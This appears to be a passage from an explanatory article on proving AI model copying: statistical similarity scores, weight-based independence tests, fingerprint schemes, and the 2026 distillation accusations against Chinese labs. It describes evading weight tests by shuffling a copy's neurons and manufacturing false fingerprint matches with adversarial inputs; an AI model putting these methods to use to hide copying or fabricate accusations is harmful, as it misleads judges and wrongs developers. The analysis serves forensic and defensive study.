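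A simplified version of the score uses final answers. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the adjusted score is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42.

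A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would. Real models that never copied each other usually score higher, so the adjusted score also has to be compared with the scores of such models. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### From a positive test to a probability

Suppose a tester sets a similarity threshold for calling a model a copy. The test flags 80% of real copies and 1% of honest models. Before the test, the tester thinks 5% of models like the suspect are copies.

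Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are copies, and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are not copies, but with a 1% false-alarm rate the test flags 9.5 of them on average. The probability that a flagged model is a copy is therefore 40/(40 + 9.5), or about 81%, not the 99% someone might guess from the false-alarm rate alone.

The answer changes a good deal with the inputs.

| What changes | Probability of copying after a positive test |
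|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| 1% of such models are copies | 45% |
| 50% of such models are copies | 99% |
| The test flags 5% of honest models | 46% |
| The test flags 0.1% of honest models | 98% |
| The test flags only 40% of copies | 68% |

Halving the detection rate weakens the evidence less than raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. A claimant who wants a persuasive test should therefore put most of the effort into testing honest models. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also hard to establish. If the test flags none of 100 honest models, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would reduce the 81% to 58%.

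Those honest models also have to be like the suspect. Suppose the claimant measured the 1% rate on unrelated models, but the suspect and the target come from the same public model. If the test flags 20% of honest models with that ancestor, the probability of copying falls to about 17%.

Testing many models to find a suspect also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a company that runs it on 100 models that aren't copies has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the results are independent. If the company publishes only the match, readers will see the 1% rate but won't know about the other 99 comparisons.

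The tester can include other evidence in the prior. If the tester judges from account records that copying is 60% likely before the comparison, the same positive result raises the probability to 99%. The tester must not count the same fact twice, for instance by choosing the suspect because its answers looked familiar and then treating that familiarity as new evidence.

### Tests of shared weights

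Some provenance tests have a mathematically proven false-alarm rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began training from separate random parameters. The tester needs the weights of both models.

The basic test works because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two models were initialized independently, the 17th neuron in one has no particular resemblance to the 17th in the other. If one is a fine-tuned version of the other, the two neurons usually resemble each other, because fine-tuning adjusts a neuron's weights but leaves it in its place.

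The tester measures the similarity of the two models' weights, then shuffles the neurons of one model 99 times, without changing what it computes, and measures again each time. If the models are independent, the original order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 results. It would therefore rank first only 1% of the time, which corresponds to a *p-value* of 1/100. A tester who accuses only when it ranks first has a false-alarm rate of 1%, whatever data the models were trained on. This assumes that the training method treats all neurons in a layer alike, as standard methods generally do.

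A faster version matches each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and checks whether the matches preserve the original order. It can produce much smaller p-values without thousands of shuffles.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. The faster version's p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. It linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 despite 750 billion tokens of further training. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

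Comparing outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, diverged more from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than two independently trained models did.

To test whether similar training causes false alarms, researchers trained two models on the same data with different random starting parameters and data order. They applied four weight-based tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 5%, about what chance would produce.

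Someone who copies a model can easily evade the basic test by shuffling the copy's neurons before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for layers in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It matches the two models' neurons twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling the neurons changes both matchings in the same way, so it no longer hides the relationship. This test also works across architectures and can identify individual layers, such as those Meta took from Llama 3.1 8B to start Llama 3.2 3B. Its false-alarm rate is unproven, but its results on 141 independent pairs were close to what a valid p-value would give.

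None of these tests detects extraction. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled from another's outputs as independent if it began from its own random parameters. If someone copies a target by fine-tuning a public Llama model on the target's answers, the test will link the copy to Llama but not to the target. A positive result can mean that both models descend from a third, so it doesn't by itself show that either developer took the other's weights.

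| Test | Access needed | False-alarm rate | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling neurons | both models' weights, same architecture | follows from a proof, under stated assumptions | shared starting weights |
| Matching neurons twice | both models' weights | estimated from independent pairs | shared weights, sometimes in particular layers |
| Similarity of outputs | answers from both models | measured on suitable controls | a connection of some kind |

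### How an accuser can manufacture a match

A false-alarm rate also holds only if the accuser followed the rules. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines schemes in which an owner proves a claim with a watermark planted in its model or with a fingerprint, a set of inputs on which the model already gives distinctive answers. The owner shows that the suspect model gives the same answers, and a judge decides whether there are enough matches.

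These schemes mostly guard against a thief who tries to disguise a copy, but an accuser can also be dishonest. Some small alterations to an input fool many models in the same way, including models the person making the alterations has never seen. An accuser can search for such inputs and register them as a fingerprint. A model that was not copied may then make the same mistakes on these inputs because it shares a weakness with the accuser's model.

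Suppose a judge requires 60 matches out of 100. With honestly chosen inputs, unrelated models match on about 10, so a false accusation is very unlikely. If the accuser picks inputs that fool most models, an unrelated model might match on 85. The judge sees the same procedure and threshold in both cases.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that their false claims always succeeded against the schemes they studied, including a claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. They argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing inputs that fool several models at once, which remains unsolved.

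*FIT-Print* (2025) tested the same kind of attack on three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, honest models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. The paper proposes a targeted fingerprint, which requires the suspect to give particular answers fixed in advance rather than simply match the accuser's model. This should make the accuser's task harder, since pushing an unknown model towards a chosen mistake is generally harder than pushing it towards any mistake.

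Registering the inputs before the suspect's release helps but isn't sufficient, because the manufactured inputs can work on models that don't exist yet. A better safeguard is for the judge to run the fingerprint on several models of similar quality that are known not to be copies. If those match too, the suspect's match isn't evidence of copying. The judge could also generate the inputs without the accuser's help.

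### The accusations of early 2026

The best-known accusations of 2026 rest on a different kind of evidence. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Mahmood gives its title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" in written testimony to the committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the memo accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models.

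The passages that Computer Weekly quotes describe how Chinese companies reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers. They also describe "multi-stage pipelines" that combine generated data, data cleaning and further training. They would support a claim about access and methods, but they do not compare a DeepSeek model with one of OpenAI's. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

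Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

The evidence came from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and reports from other companies. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's request data with the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

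This is good evidence of organised querying, if Anthropic's account is accurate. The statement reports no test of whether the three companies' models resemble Claude. Traffic records can't establish its claim that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations.

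The White House then made a similar claim in an April memo, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department also sent a cable telling diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reports that the embassy had earlier said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

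### The September accusations

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The evidence in these reports again concerns access and traffic.

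According to CyberScoop, the agencies also claimed in their advisory that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They reportedly inferred this from the scale of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence of how much a model gained. In the October benchmark, one method's copy was no more accurate with 10,000 queries than with 1,000, although that experiment was far smaller than the alleged campaigns.

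China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). With this phrase, the ministry disputes both the facts and the law but doesn't address any particular account or campaign.

In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven labs. It gives exchange counts for five of them, but the counts cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

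| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

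The averages assume that the first two periods cover all of May, June and July. The other two labs are SenseTime and MiniMax. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic put Alibaba's traffic at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

The counts also mix different activities. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its development software as well as to collect training data. In one ten-day period, most of the exchanges attributed to Zhipu were for cleaning up answers it had already collected. Moonshot's traffic included customers' questions that it relayed to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sometimes used the same proxy accounts, which makes it harder to tell which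 company made each request.

### What the records can support

Traffic normally shows that someone collected answers, but not that they trained a model on them. In the September report, Anthropic goes further than the February statement and says that some labs used Claude for the training work itself. SenseTime, for example, allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor its training runs. Alibaba's requests allegedly contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, in a form the company could convert into training examples.

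If these descriptions are accurate, they are much better evidence of copying than a high similarity score. A model developed without copying can make the same errors as Claude because of common training data or convergence, but neither explains a training run that Claude helped to launch. The descriptions are hard to verify because Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, holds the records and has published only summaries and selected details.

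| Claim | Evidence in Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|
| Somebody queried Claude on a large scale through false accounts | account and traffic records |
| The named labs were responsible | request data, infrastructure, timing and, in some February cases, reports from other companies |
| The labs trained models on the answers | descriptions of their data-processing and training work |
| The resulting models owe much of their ability to Claude | no measurement of the accused models |

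Supporting the last claim would require measuring how much of the gap each model closed and comparing the result with a matched-training control. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That finding makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect on Qwen or Kimi. Anthropic still states as fact that Alibaba distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

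Similarity tests could provide better evidence of copying if they used the dates of the campaigns. MiniMax allegedly switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. A tester could check whether MiniMax's next release shared more unusual errors with that Claude model than its previous release had, and compare any increase with that of unrelated models over the same months. Shared training data and general convergence would tend to make the unrelated models more similar to Claude too, so a much larger increase for MiniMax would be harder to explain without copying.

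For a more direct check, an independent examiner with access to both companies' records could search the accused lab's training data for exchanges that also appear in Anthropic's logs. Long identical answers to the same unusual prompts would show that the lab had collected them, and the examiner could use the lab's training records to identify which models had been trained on them.
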